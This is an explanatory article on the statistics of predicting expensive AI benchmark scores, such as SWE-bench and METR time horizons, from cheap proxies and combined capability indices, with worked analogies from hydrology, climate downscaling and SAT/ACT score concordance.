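Measuring a proxy benchmark's reliability by running it several times probably overestimates it. Suppose a model knows a lot of chemistry, which raises its score on a science proxy but doesn't help it fix software. This advantage appears in every run, so an analyst comparing runs would count it as signal, although it acts as noise when predicting a coding score. Dividing the slope by a reliability that is too high leaves the slope too flat. Comparing several different proxies would catch more of this error.

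Small calibration sets also limit what correction can achieve. In Fontanari and Santos's simulations with as few as 25 cases, when the true slope was shallow and the target noisy, the least-squares slope was often closest to the truth because it varied less from sample to sample. Even with the exact value of $\beta$, the analyst still has to shrink the newer model's score toward the mean of that model's own group. Applying the true slope of 1 directly to the score of 2.5 gives 2.5, while shrinking the score first gives 2.25.

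### Models chosen for their high scores

The model with the highest proxy score is likely to have positive errors in that score. In groups of twenty from the newer generation, the leader's proxy score averages 3.32 but its true ability averages 2.66, so half of its lead over the group mean is noise. In the older generation, where abilities vary more, noise accounts for a fifth of the lead. The leader's score therefore needs to shrink more toward the group mean when the models are closer in ability.

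The correct formula already makes this allowance. It gives the average for all models with a given proxy score in a given population, and that average doesn't change because the analyst noticed the model at the top of a list. For the newer leader with a score of 3.32, it gives 2.66. The old least-squares line also gives 2.66, but only because two errors cancel at this score, since its slope is too steep for the newer generation and its average is too low. Variance-preserving transfer gives 3.32, which is 0.66 too high.

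The leading model does change from one set of tests to another. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) took 148 models from public leaderboards and randomly split their 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times. The same model led on both sets in only about 8% of splits. This figure exaggerates the instability, because the top two models overall were only 0.07 standard deviations apart and a small disturbance could swap them. But it does show that a narrow lead on a few benchmarks is weak evidence about the ranking on others.

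A model that leads on the proxy but does worse on the target has therefore not necessarily been trained to pass the proxy. Horace Secrist made a well-known mistake of this kind in a 1933 study of companies, when he treated their drift toward average results as evidence of an economic tendency toward mediocrity. Harold Hotelling showed that Secrist had mistaken temporary luck for a law of business, as Fontanari and Santos recount.

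Selective reporting creates a different bias. If a developer runs five equally good proxies with independent errors of variance 0.25 and publishes only the highest score, that score is on average 0.58 above the model's true ability. For an older-generation model with a published score of 2.5, the best straight-line estimate of its target score falls from 2.0 to about 1.7. Ordinary shrinkage doesn't account for this because it assumes that errors average zero.

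If every developer in the calibration set selected results the same way, the fitted line would already include the bias. The bias becomes a problem when a new developer had more results to choose from, or when the calibration scores come from an independent evaluator but the new score comes from the developer. Analysts can avoid most of this problem by choosing the proxy before they see the scores and using the same one for every model.

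### Weaker correlations among the strongest models

Epoch AI's correlation of 0.73 is probably too high for the strongest models because it was calculated across models with a wide range of ability. Among strong models alone, the differences in ability are smaller but the noise is just as large, so the correlation is weaker, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

The effect on the two slopes depends on how the group was narrowed. The table shows the results of several narrowing rules for the older generation in the worked example, with the newer generation for comparison.

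| Calibration models | Correlation | Least-squares slope | Variance-preserving slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All older models | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Top half by proxy score | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Top tenth by proxy score | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.66 |
| Top half by target score | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Newer generation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Choosing calibration models by proxy score leaves the least-squares line unchanged, because that line gives the average target score at each proxy score, and dropping models with low proxy scores doesn't change those averages. But it makes the variance-preserving line much steeper, because the range of proxy scores narrows more than the range of target scores. Choosing models by target score flattens both lines. This can happen when a public table lists only models that did well on the target. True ability varies less within the newer generation of models,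 where the least-squares slope falls but the variance-preserving slope stays at 1. An analyst who fits a line only to "frontier models" needs to know whether they were chosen by proxy score, target score, or generation.

In Wang's leaderboard data, benchmarks are less correlated among stronger models. He reports an effective number of independent dimensions in the scores, which rises as correlations weaken. On the 12 benchmarks, it was 2.1 for all 295 models and 4.8 for the stronger half. By his definition, those values correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) correlation between two benchmarks of 0.65 and 0.37, respectively. In a set of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, the typical correlation was 0.69 for all models and 0.32 for the top tenth.

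Part of this drop occurs because Wang picked the strong models by their average over the same benchmarks. A model with a poor score on one benchmark can get into the top group only if it did well on others, which lowers the correlations within the group. Picking models from the top of any combined leaderboard has the same effect.

Wang also reports that a regression's median $R^2$, the share of the variance in a benchmark that it explains, fell from 0.984 for all models to 0.876 for the stronger half. The 0.984 is probably a mistake, because his appendix lists it as the highest of the 12 values for all models and lists 0.946 as the median. If the median was 0.946, the unexplained share still more than doubled, from about 5% to 12%.

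These values are much too high to use as estimates of how well a cheap benchmark predicts an expensive one. Wang's predictors were five principal components, which are weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. He computed them from the same 12 benchmarks he was predicting, so he used each benchmark's own scores to predict it. For one benchmark, MMLU, he repeated the regression with components from the other 11, and $R^2$ was still 0.90. But an analyst with a single proxy would have far less information than he had with 11 benchmarks.

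A comparison between separate sets of benchmarks is closer to the real task. Wang ranked models on six older benchmarks and again on six newer ones. The two rankings put about 62% of pairs of models in the same order, against 50% for random rankings. Among the top twenty models, the figure was 59%. With so few models, that small drop could easily be chance, but agreement was already low across all the models. Most models on these leaderboards are openly available, and the correlations could be different among the strongest commercial models.

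## The same choice in hydrology, climate science and testing

Hydrologists, climate scientists and exam designers have used these methods on far more data than AI benchmarks provide, and they don't agree on which is best. Some hydrologists stretch their predictions so that they vary as much as the target does. Some climate scientists call that a mistake and add noise instead. The two groups need different things from their predictions, and their predictors also differ in how informative they are about the target.

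### Extending a river's record

Engineers planning a water supply need to know how dry a river gets in its worst years. If the river's gauge has only ten years of data, they can estimate the missing decades from a nearby river with a longer record. In *A Comparison of Four Streamflow Record Extension Techniques*, Hirsch (1982) tested least squares, regression plus noise, and two versions of a method he called maintenance of variance extension, or MOVE. MOVE.1 is variance-preserving transfer. MOVE.2 fits a similar line, but it estimates the means and standard deviations from the entire longer record, including the years when only one gauge was running.

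Hirsch began with simulated flows that followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one set of 2,000 trials, the two gauges' records overlapped for ten flows, the correlation was 0.7, and each method filled in another fifty flows. The lowest of sixty such flows should average −2.32.

| Method | Variance of the extended record (true value 1) | Average error in the lowest flow | Typical error in the lowest flow |
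|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.64 | +0.48 | 0.80 |
| Regression plus noise | 1.01 | +0.06 | 0.71 |
| MOVE.1 | 1.14 | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| MOVE.2 | 1.00 | +0.06 | 0.67 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which would be 0.44 even for sixty real flows because the lowest flow varies by chance. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the same results apply to the highest flows with the signs reversed. Least squares would put the highest flow 0.48 too low on average.

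MOVE.1 removed most of the bias, but its typical error was no smaller than that of least squares. At a correlation of 0.5 it was slightly larger, 0.93 against 0.91. With ten shared flows, the ratio of the two standard deviations is a rough estimate, and MOVE.1 uses that ratio as the slope of its line. An analyst with ten calibration models would have the same problem. The steeper line would get the highest score about right on average over many such analyses, but in any one it could miss by as much as least squares. With twenty shared flows and a correlation of 0.7, MOVE.1 had a slightly smaller error than least squares, 0.60 against 0.62, and MOVE.2 had the smallest, 0.54.

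Hirsch then used real river data, fifty years of monthly flows at seven gauges in west central Virginia. He treated one gauge as if it had only ten years of data, filled in the other forty from a neighbouring gauge, and compared the lowest flows in the filled-in record with the lowest in the real one. Repeating this for every pair of gauges and each of the five decades gave 210 tests. He worked with the logarithms of the flows, and their median correlation between gauges was 0.90.

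Least squares made droughts look too mild. About three quarters of its estimates for the lowest one-month and three-month flows were too high, and the median estimate was up to 11% too high. Both MOVE methods had median estimates within 2% of the real flows. Hirsch did not test floods, but the logarithms of the flows were nearly symmetrical, so least squares would probably have underestimated the highest monthly flows.

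Regression plus noise made the driest single months too dry and the driest six-month periods too wet. The real flows had fewer extreme values than a bell curve with the same spread, so bell-curve noise made single months too extreme. Hirsch also drew the noise independently for each month, so it partly cancelled over six months, whereas real dry spells tend to last. For three-month periods, the two errors roughly balanced.

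These results support variance-preserving transfer for Hirsch's purpose, which was to produce a realistic record for one site. But the rivers were strongly correlated, and at a correlation of 0.90, keeping the full spread raises the mean squared error by only about 5%, so the method's main drawback is small here. The 210 tests also reuse seven rivers from one region, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent tests. Regression plus noise failed partly because the noise had the wrong shape and no persistence, which a better noise model could have fixed.

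### The dispute over inflation in climate science

Global climate models calculate the weather for grid boxes too large to show how much rain falls in one valley. Downscaling predicts the local weather from the large-scale weather, often by least squares, but the predictions vary too little from day to day. Some climate scientists correct this by multiplying the predictions by whatever number gives them the observed variance, a method called inflation. With a single predictor, inflation is the same as variance-preserving transfer.

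Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of “Inflation” in Statistical Downscaling*, argued that inflation treats all local variation as if the large-scale weather had caused it. He cited a study in which two very similar large-scale situations produced markedly different rainfall. He also noted that two runs of a regional climate model with the same large-scale weather diverge when their starting conditions differ slightly. Inflation can't reproduce these differences because it always turns the same large-scale weather into the same local weather. Von Storch recommended adding noise and, unlike Hirsch, allowed the noise to persist over time or to depend on the large-scale situation.

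He also warned that inflation exaggerates the effect of a change in the large-scale climate. At a correlation of 0.8, inflation predicts a local change 25% larger than least squares does. The least-squares prediction is right if the large-scale variable has no measurement error.

This warning applies less well to AI benchmarks, because noise in the proxy makes the least-squares line too flat to predict how much scores change from one generation of models to the next. Von Storch's other objection applies fully, since two models with the same GPQA score can differ widely in how well they fix software.

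*Working Group I*, the scientific volume of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), listed both inflation and added noise as ways to restore the missing variability. Von Storch noted that nobody had yet compared the two methods directly.

Maraun (2013), in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, found similar faults in quantile mapping, which matches the whole distribution, not only its mean and variance. In the simplest version, the analyst ranks the simulated days and the observed days separately by rainfall, then gives each simulated day the rainfall of the observed day with the same rank.

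Maraun applied this to a single grid box, about 25 km across, in the Harz Mountains of Germany. He converted its simulated daily rainfall separately for each of 20 rain gauges inside the box. The method guarantees that each gauge gets exactly the right distribution of daily rainfall. But when he averaged the 20 gauges, the heaviest days were roughly 30% too wet, and too many days had no rain at any gauge.

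The errors arose because the method calculated rainfall at all 20 gauges from the same simulated number. A storm can soak one valley and miss the next, but in the converted data every gauge had its wettest day on the same date. The method also kept the gauges in the same order of rainfall every day. Stiege, on a hill, is wetter on average than Thale, in a valley. Thale gets more rain than Stiege on some real days, but it never did in the converted data.

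An analyst who predicts several target benchmarks from one proxy would make the same mistake. Suppose each of five targets has a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, and the prediction errors on different targets are unrelated. Variance-preserving transfer gives each target the right spread of scores, but it makes the spread of the five-benchmark average about 19% too wide, because the same model leads on every predicted benchmark, while real models have mixed strengths. Maraun advised correcting total rainfall directly when the total is what matters. Likewise, an analyst who wants the average of five benchmarks should predict that average directly.

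Quantile mapping also changed some trends. At Thale, it raised the highest winter rainfall values, near the start of the record, by about 80% and the lower values, near the end, by about 30%, which made a downward trend steeper. Maraun found similar effects at the other gauges where the trend was already strong. He did not run a noise method on the same data, so his results don't show how much better noise would have done. Climate scientists were still debating the subject when Glahn (2016) responded to Maraun's paper in *Comment on “Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling”*.

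### Converting scores between two exams

American colleges often need to compare applicants who took different admission exams, the SAT or the ACT. In *Correspondences Between ACT™ and SAT® I Scores*, Dorans (1999) distinguished two ways to compare scores. A prediction is the average score on one exam among students with a given score on the other. A concordance pairs scores that have the same percentile rank among students who took both, so the 90th percentile on one exam is matched to the 90th percentile on the other. Dorans found these pairs by equipercentile matching, which is another name for quantile mapping. Matching only the means and standard deviations gives the straight-line version, variance-preserving transfer.

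The data covered 103,525 students who took both the SAT and the ACT within 217 days of each other. The table compares the two methods for students with equal scores on the ACT's English and reading tests. Each of these ACT tests has a maximum score of 36, and the SAT verbal scale runs from 200 to 800. The middle row applies Dorans's prediction equation to scores of 23.

| ACT English and reading scores | SAT verbal by concordance | SAT verbal by prediction |
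|---|---|---|
| 36 and 36 | 800 | 740 |
| 23 and 23 | 530 | 530 |
| 13 and 13 | 340 | 370 |

The methods agree near the average but differ increasingly toward both ends, even though the combined ACT score has a correlation of 0.88 with the SAT verbal score. Students with perfect ACT scores average about 740 on the SAT because some of them did unusually well on the ACT.

A concordance can be read in either direction, so a total of 125 on the four ACT tests corresponds to 1400 on the SAT and vice versa. Prediction equations can't be reversed this way, which is why inverting the published GPQA equation earlier gave SWE-bench predictions that were too extreme.

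Dorans pointed out that using predictions to choose between applicants can be unfair. A student with perfect ACT scores would get a predicted SAT verbal score of 740 and would rank behind someone who took the SAT and scored 760. Weak ACT students would gain, because the prediction moves their scores up toward the average. A leaderboard that fills its gaps with least-squares predictions would do the same to AI models. A strong model with a predicted score would usually rank lower than if someone had tested it. Variance-preserving transfer treats tested and untested models more evenly, but many individual scores would be wrong.

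How much error is acceptable depends on the correlation. Dorans measured it by how much knowing one score reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Dorans suggested that a concordance requires one score to reduce the uncertainty about the other by at least half, which means a correlation of at least 0.866, though he admitted that any cutoff is arbitrary. The SAT and ACT total scores meet this cutoff, with a correlation of 0.92. The ACT science test has a correlation of only 0.82 with the SAT total, and Dorans concluded that scores like this can be used for prediction but not concordance. GPQA and SWE-bench are further below the cutoff, with a correlation of 0.72, so knowing one score reduces the uncertainty about the other by only 31%.

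Dorans also required the exams to test similar things. Matching the distribution of social security numbers to that of SAT scores is possible but meaningless. This requirement is harder to meet in AI, where the cheap test is often a set of questions and the expensive one is a long practical task.

A concordance also depends on the group whose scores were used to build it. The students in Dorans's data were not a random sample and scored above the national average on both exams. *SAT and ACT Comparison*, a guide from the SAT's owner, the College Board, tells colleges to read a converted score as a rank among students who took both tests at about the same time. It also warns against using the tables to convert a group's average or median.

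The psychometrician Frederic Lord set the strictest standard for interchangeable scores. As Wallin and Wiberg (2024) explain in *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating*, his rule is that people of equal ability should have the same distribution of converted scores whichever test they take. In the errors-in-variables model from the previous section, a single straight line can satisfy this rule only if noise is the same fraction of the signal on both tests. Variance-preserving transfer recovers the true slope under exactly the same condition. Wallin and Wiberg instead fit separate conversions for people of different ability, using an extra test or background information to sort them. Each conversion needs its own sample, and 34 AI models are too few to divide this way.

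### Why the best individual estimates are bunched together

When statisticians rate hospitals or schools, posterior means are the best estimates one by one, but as Shen and Louis noted, they can give a poor picture of the whole group. The reason is a general rule about variance. For true values $\theta$ and data $y$,

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \text{Var}\big(E[\theta \mid y]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(\theta \mid y)\big].$$

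The left side is the variance of the true values. The first term on the right is the variance of the posterior means, and the second is the average remaining uncertainty about each case. Unless the data remove all uncertainty, the posterior means are less spread out than the true values. The rule doesn't assume a normal distribution or a linear relationship, so switching from least squares to a more flexible prediction method wouldn't remove the bunching.

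*Constrained Bayes* estimates restore the spread. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes how Thomas Louis derived them in 1984 by minimising squared error while requiring the estimates to have the right mean and variance for the group. This increases each posterior mean's distance from the group average by the same factor.

The older generation of AI models in the previous section shows the size of the effect. True ability has a variance of 1, and the proxy's errors have a variance of 0.25. For a model with a proxy score of 2.5, the posterior mean of its ability is 2.0 and the constrained estimate is about 2.24. Across the generation, the raw scores have a variance of 1.25, which is too high, and the posterior means have a variance of 0.8, which is too low. The constrained estimates have the correct variance of 1. Their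 mean squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.20 for the posterior means and 0.25 for the raw scores.

In this simple case, constrained Bayes is the same as variance-preserving transfer from the proxy score to true ability. Error rises only slightly because the proxy is reliable, and it would rise more with a noisier one. Constrained Bayes is designed to match the spread of true abilities, while an analyst predicting a benchmark usually wants the spread of measured scores, including their noise.

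Constrained estimates match only the mean and the variance, and *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* warns that they can fit a strongly skewed group poorly. Shen and Louis's triple-goal estimates use the whole distribution. The analyst estimates the distribution of true values for the group, ranks the cases, and gives each case the value for its rank. The highest-ranked of twenty hospitals gets a value near the top of the estimated distribution even if its posterior mean is lower. This resembles quantile mapping, except that the distribution already allows for noise in the data.

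Besides individual values, ranks and the overall distribution, a reader may want to know how many true values lie above a threshold and which ones they are. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) treats these "exceedances" as a separate goal. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026), a simulation study of trials run at many sites, compares raw estimates, posterior means, constrained Bayes and triple-goal estimates separately on individual effects, ranks and the overall distribution. Prediction methods for AI models should also be tested separately on each goal, because one overall error score would favour the method that is best at predicting individual models' scores.

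### Which results apply to a few dozen AI models

A few dozen models are enough for rough estimates of a mean and a standard deviation. With the 34 models in Amin's data, the variance-preserving slope from GPQA to SWE-bench was 1.40, with a standard error of about 0.17. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose GPQA score was 14.6 points above average, this adds about 2.5 points of uncertainty to the SWE-bench prediction. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats models from the same developer as independent.

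Percentile matching needs much more data, especially at the top. In Dorans's sample, 216 students had perfect scores on both ACT tests and 432 had a perfect SAT verbal score, while the top percentile in Amin's data is a single model. Percentile matching would pair the highest GPQA score, 94.3, with the highest SWE-bench score, 80.9. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later with a GPQA score of 94.2, so the method could predict a SWE-bench score of at most 80.9, but the model scored 87.6. The method can't make a prediction for a GPQA score above 94.3 unless the analyst adds a rule for extrapolating. It is a poor choice for record-breaking models, although with thousands of cases it can follow a curved relation better than a straight line can.

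Choosing the best proxy is also harder with few models. When Hirsch used only the neighbouring river with the highest correlation, the interquartile range of his results was 37% narrower on average. He had 120 months of shared data for each choice. If those months were independent, a measured correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.93. For GPQA and SWE-bench, with 34 models and a correlation of 0.72, the interval is about 0.50 to 0.85. An analyst who picks the most correlated of twenty proxies from a sample that small will probably overestimate how good that proxy is.

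Exam designers can avoid testing everyone twice by giving different versions of a test to two random groups from the same population, a design that Wallin and Wiberg describe. The groups differ in ability only by chance, so any other difference between their scores comes from the tests. AI evaluators can't assume equal ability, because the models that METR has the staff to test are not a random sample of all models. If they are stronger than the rest, matching their target scores to the proxy scores of all models would make every prediction too high.

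MOVE.2 seems well suited to AI because it uses every proxy score, and many more models have proxy scores than target scores. But its advantage in Hirsch's trials could disappear for a group of new models. Hirsch assumed that the relation between the two rivers stayed the same over the whole period. MOVE.2 also estimates the average of the missing target scores with the least-squares slope, which is too flat when the proxy is noisy and the untested models are better than the tested ones. For the newer generation in the previous section, it would put the average target score at 1.6 when the true average was 2.0.

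Independent noise is also a problem when predicting AI scores. The errors for related models are correlated, as they were for the eight Anthropic models in Amin's data, so an analyst who adds noise should give each developer's models a shared error as well as individual ones. The size of that shared error is hard to estimate from Amin's data, which cover only ten developers, some with very few models.

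## Combining many benchmarks on one capability scale

Thirty-four calibration models are too few to reliably pick the best of twenty proxy benchmarks, but an analyst can combine all twenty, which averages out much of the noise in each. Epoch AI publishes one such combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A combined score predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do, but it is least certain for the strongest models.

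### Fitting one number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark follows an S-curve:

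$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the public scale. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more points to do so on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

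Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models' scores connect their benchmarks. Models with three or fewer scores are hard to place on the scale, so the team left them out.

The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them and halving every slope, would leave the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore anchored the scale to WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has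 2.65. The public index instead uses two models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The program also adds a penalty proportional to the squares of the parameters, with a strength of 0.1. Without it, a model with perfect scores on all its benchmarks would have no finite best estimate of capability, because raising the estimate would always bring the expected scores closer to 100%. The penalty keeps the estimate finite by pulling large values toward zero.

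### What saturation does to the highest estimates

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its maximum. Near the maximum the S-curve is almost flat, so a large change in capability barely changes the expected score. An expected score of $p$ changes by $\alpha_b\,p(1-p)$ per unit of capability, and the squared error caused by a small error in the capability estimate is proportional to the square of that rate. A score of 95% therefore constrains the capability estimate only about 1/28 as strongly as a score of 50% on the same benchmark.

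The penalty therefore lowers the estimates most for highly capable models with few informative scores. A newly released record-breaking model usually fits this description. If the penalty also flattens the benchmarks' slopes, it stretches the capability scale and partly offsets the lower estimates, so the size of the net effect is uncertain.

Epoch AI has since changed the method, in a report that its staff page *Alexander Barry* dates to 4 November 2026. The new fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each parameter. Before using any scores, it treats all capabilities within a very wide range as equally likely, which avoids pulling the top estimates down. It also assumes that scores near 0% or 100% are less noisy than scores in the middle, which makes a score of 95% about 1/5 as informative as a score of 50%, rather than 1/28.

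A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Without that rule, the range of plausible capabilities for a model with nearly perfect scores would extend much further up than down, and the mean that Epoch AI reports would lie above the midpoint of the range. Any remaining distortion from saturation is therefore more likely to raise the top estimates than to lower them.

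The choice of an S-curve also affects how much a given score gain counts. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 54% implies a gain of 0.8 points on the index, while going from 95% to 99% implies 7.9. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gain from 95% to 99% equals more than six months of progress.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data as well as the S-curve did, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864, so the data don't show which shape is closer to the truth. However, the two shapes can imply very different capabilities near the maximum score. If they are equally steep in the middle, a score of 99% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 167 on the S-curve and 155 on the straight line.

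Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A perfect model would have scored only about 57%, so a fit to the raw scores would have underestimated its capability. Epoch AI therefore rescales the scores so that the highest possible one counts as 100%, which turns a raw 40% into about 70%, though this corrects only for known errors.

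Other features of the data can make the highest estimates too high. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the best one, which creates the same upward bias as a developer publishing only its highest result. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty is overestimated gets a capability estimate that is too high.

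### Too few hard benchmarks

A benchmark can place the best model precisely on the capability index only for a short time. ARC-AGI scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 points on the index, and the best models gain about 14 points a year, so they would pass through that range in less than a year. A benchmark with a gentler slope stays useful for longer but separates models less well. Going from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected ARC-AGI score by 24 percentage points and the expected WeirdML score by only 10.

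Adding private tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, the company wrote that most of these benchmarks were below the model's level. It had few benchmarks hard enough to estimate the model's score precisely, and the error bars were large.

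Even those error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, the refits probably vary less than they would with entirely new sets of benchmarks. For a simple average of independent scores, they would vary half as much. Refitting also can't detect errors caused by a kind of task that none of the benchmarks include.

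Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also used the index to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It estimated that the recent rate of progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which of three earlier models it used to divide the two periods. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend but didn't know whether later models would continue the faster pace.

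Evaluators rarely run old benchmarks on new models, so comparing early and recent models depends on a chain of models in between. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026), an independent extension of the index, had only 6% of the possible scores. One of its four skills grouped older question-answering tests, and no frontier model had scores on the eight tests that defined that skill most clearly. Recent models' estimates for that skill therefore came mainly from the analysts' starting assumptions.

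### From capability to time horizon

Capability scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Ho and colleagues converted them into time horizons. They took the models that also had a METR time horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of them, and tested the line on the rest. In minutes, the result is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}.$$

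This gives a predicted horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 on the original task suite, so the estimate is about 30% too high. The predicted horizon grows exponentially with capability, doubling with every increase of 0.19, so a capability estimate that is 0.2 too low cuts the horizon by more than half.

The $R^2$ was 0.85. The same test with GPQA Diamond alone, using scores converted to logits (the logarithm of the odds of success), gave 0.75. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data to be tested, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62.

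Six benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each had at most 13 models with a time horizon, about half as many as the combined score had. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, such a high value can easily arise by chance. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, a regularly updated question set, had negative values, meaning they predicted the held-out models less accurately than a constant average would. SWE-bench has much in common with METR's software tasks, so a small or narrow sample is a likely explanation for its negative value.

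The combined score covered about 26 models, which left only about ten for testing. Because the team split the models at random, most of the test models were probably no stronger than the best models used to fit the line. The models also covered a wide range of capability, which raises $R^2$. The result supports using the index to fill in missing horizons within that range, but it is weaker evidence that the index can predict the horizon of a record-breaking model.

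The higher correlation from combining benchmarks also makes the two prediction methods disagree less. If 0.85 is the squared correlation among the calibration models, the correlation is 0.92, and the variance-preserving slope is 3.69 divided by 0.92, or 4.0. For a model one unit above the average capability, variance-preserving transfer then predicts a time horizon 37% longer than least squares does. For a model equally far above average in standard deviations on a benchmark with the median $R^2$ of 0.62, it would predict a horizon 2.3 times as long as least squares does. Even a 37% difference can change whether a model is predicted to cross a threshold.

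If the penalty on capabilities compresses the calibration models' capability estimates, the fitted line from capability to horizon becomes steeper, which partly compensates. But the penalty lowers a new model's estimate further if that model has fewer informative scores than the calibration models, so the line predicts too short a horizon for it. Analysts can reduce this problem by estimating the calibration models' capabilities from the same benchmarks that the new model has taken.

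The current public index also has a circularity problem when it is used to predict METR's time horizons. The 38 benchmarks in the original study did not include these time horizons, but Epoch AI now lists them among the index's 59 inputs. The index values of the models used to fit the relation therefore partly reflect the results being predicted, while the value for a model that METR hasn't tested does not. This makes the fitted relation look more accurate than it will be for new models. Refitting the index without METR's results would remove the problem.

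### Models with the same capability but different strengths

A single capability number predicts benchmark scores best for models with typical strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its capability number predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

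These differences can change which model comes first. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that rate still applied, Astra's time horizon would be about 30% longer than Fable 5.1's based on the general scores, but about a third shorter based on the software scores.

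The software index is the more natural choice for a target made of software tasks. But it uses fewer benchmarks, so its scores are noisier, and two unusual results could change a model's score substantially.

Capability can also be split into several skills. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-skill scale predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did. But the scores alone did not determine the four skills, and separate runs of the fit produced different ones. The analysts had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the last. That assumption is reasonable on average, but it most affects the estimates for new models with few scores.

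The conversion to time horizons is also less reliable for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, collected public records for 62 AI systems. Of these, 26 had METR time horizons, but none of the 35 open-weight systems did. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, a line fitted to closed models could overestimate the horizons of open-weight ones.

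### The same scores on different scales

In the ECI's formula, the logit of a model's score on a benchmark is $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, which is linear in the model's capability $C_m$. If the formula is right, plotting models' logits on any two benchmarks against each other also gives a straight line, but plotting their percentage scores generally gives a curve.

Costa tested how much this matters with six systems that had scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The least-squares slope for predicting MMLU-Pro from MMLU was 0.976 on logits, 1.312 on percentages and 1.984 on logarithms of the scores. On logits, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.793 to 1.159, so the true slope could easily be 1.

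Costa's slopes affect predictions much more for strong models than for typical ones. Suppose all three lines pass through a hypothetical model that scores 80% on MMLU and 55% on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the MMLU-Pro scores each line would predict for stronger models.

| MMLU score | Predicted on percentages | Predicted on logarithms | Predicted on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 62% | 62% | 63% |
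| 90% | 68% | 69% | 73% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 85% |

At 85% on MMLU, the predictions differ by about 1 percentage point, but at 95% they differ by about 10. Switching from least squares to variance-preserving transfer can change the top prediction less than switching from percentages to logits. Predictions made with logits can't exceed 100%, but Costa notes that this advantage doesn't make logits the only valid choice. MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning than MMLU, so the six systems' scores aren't evidence that the tests measure the same ability.

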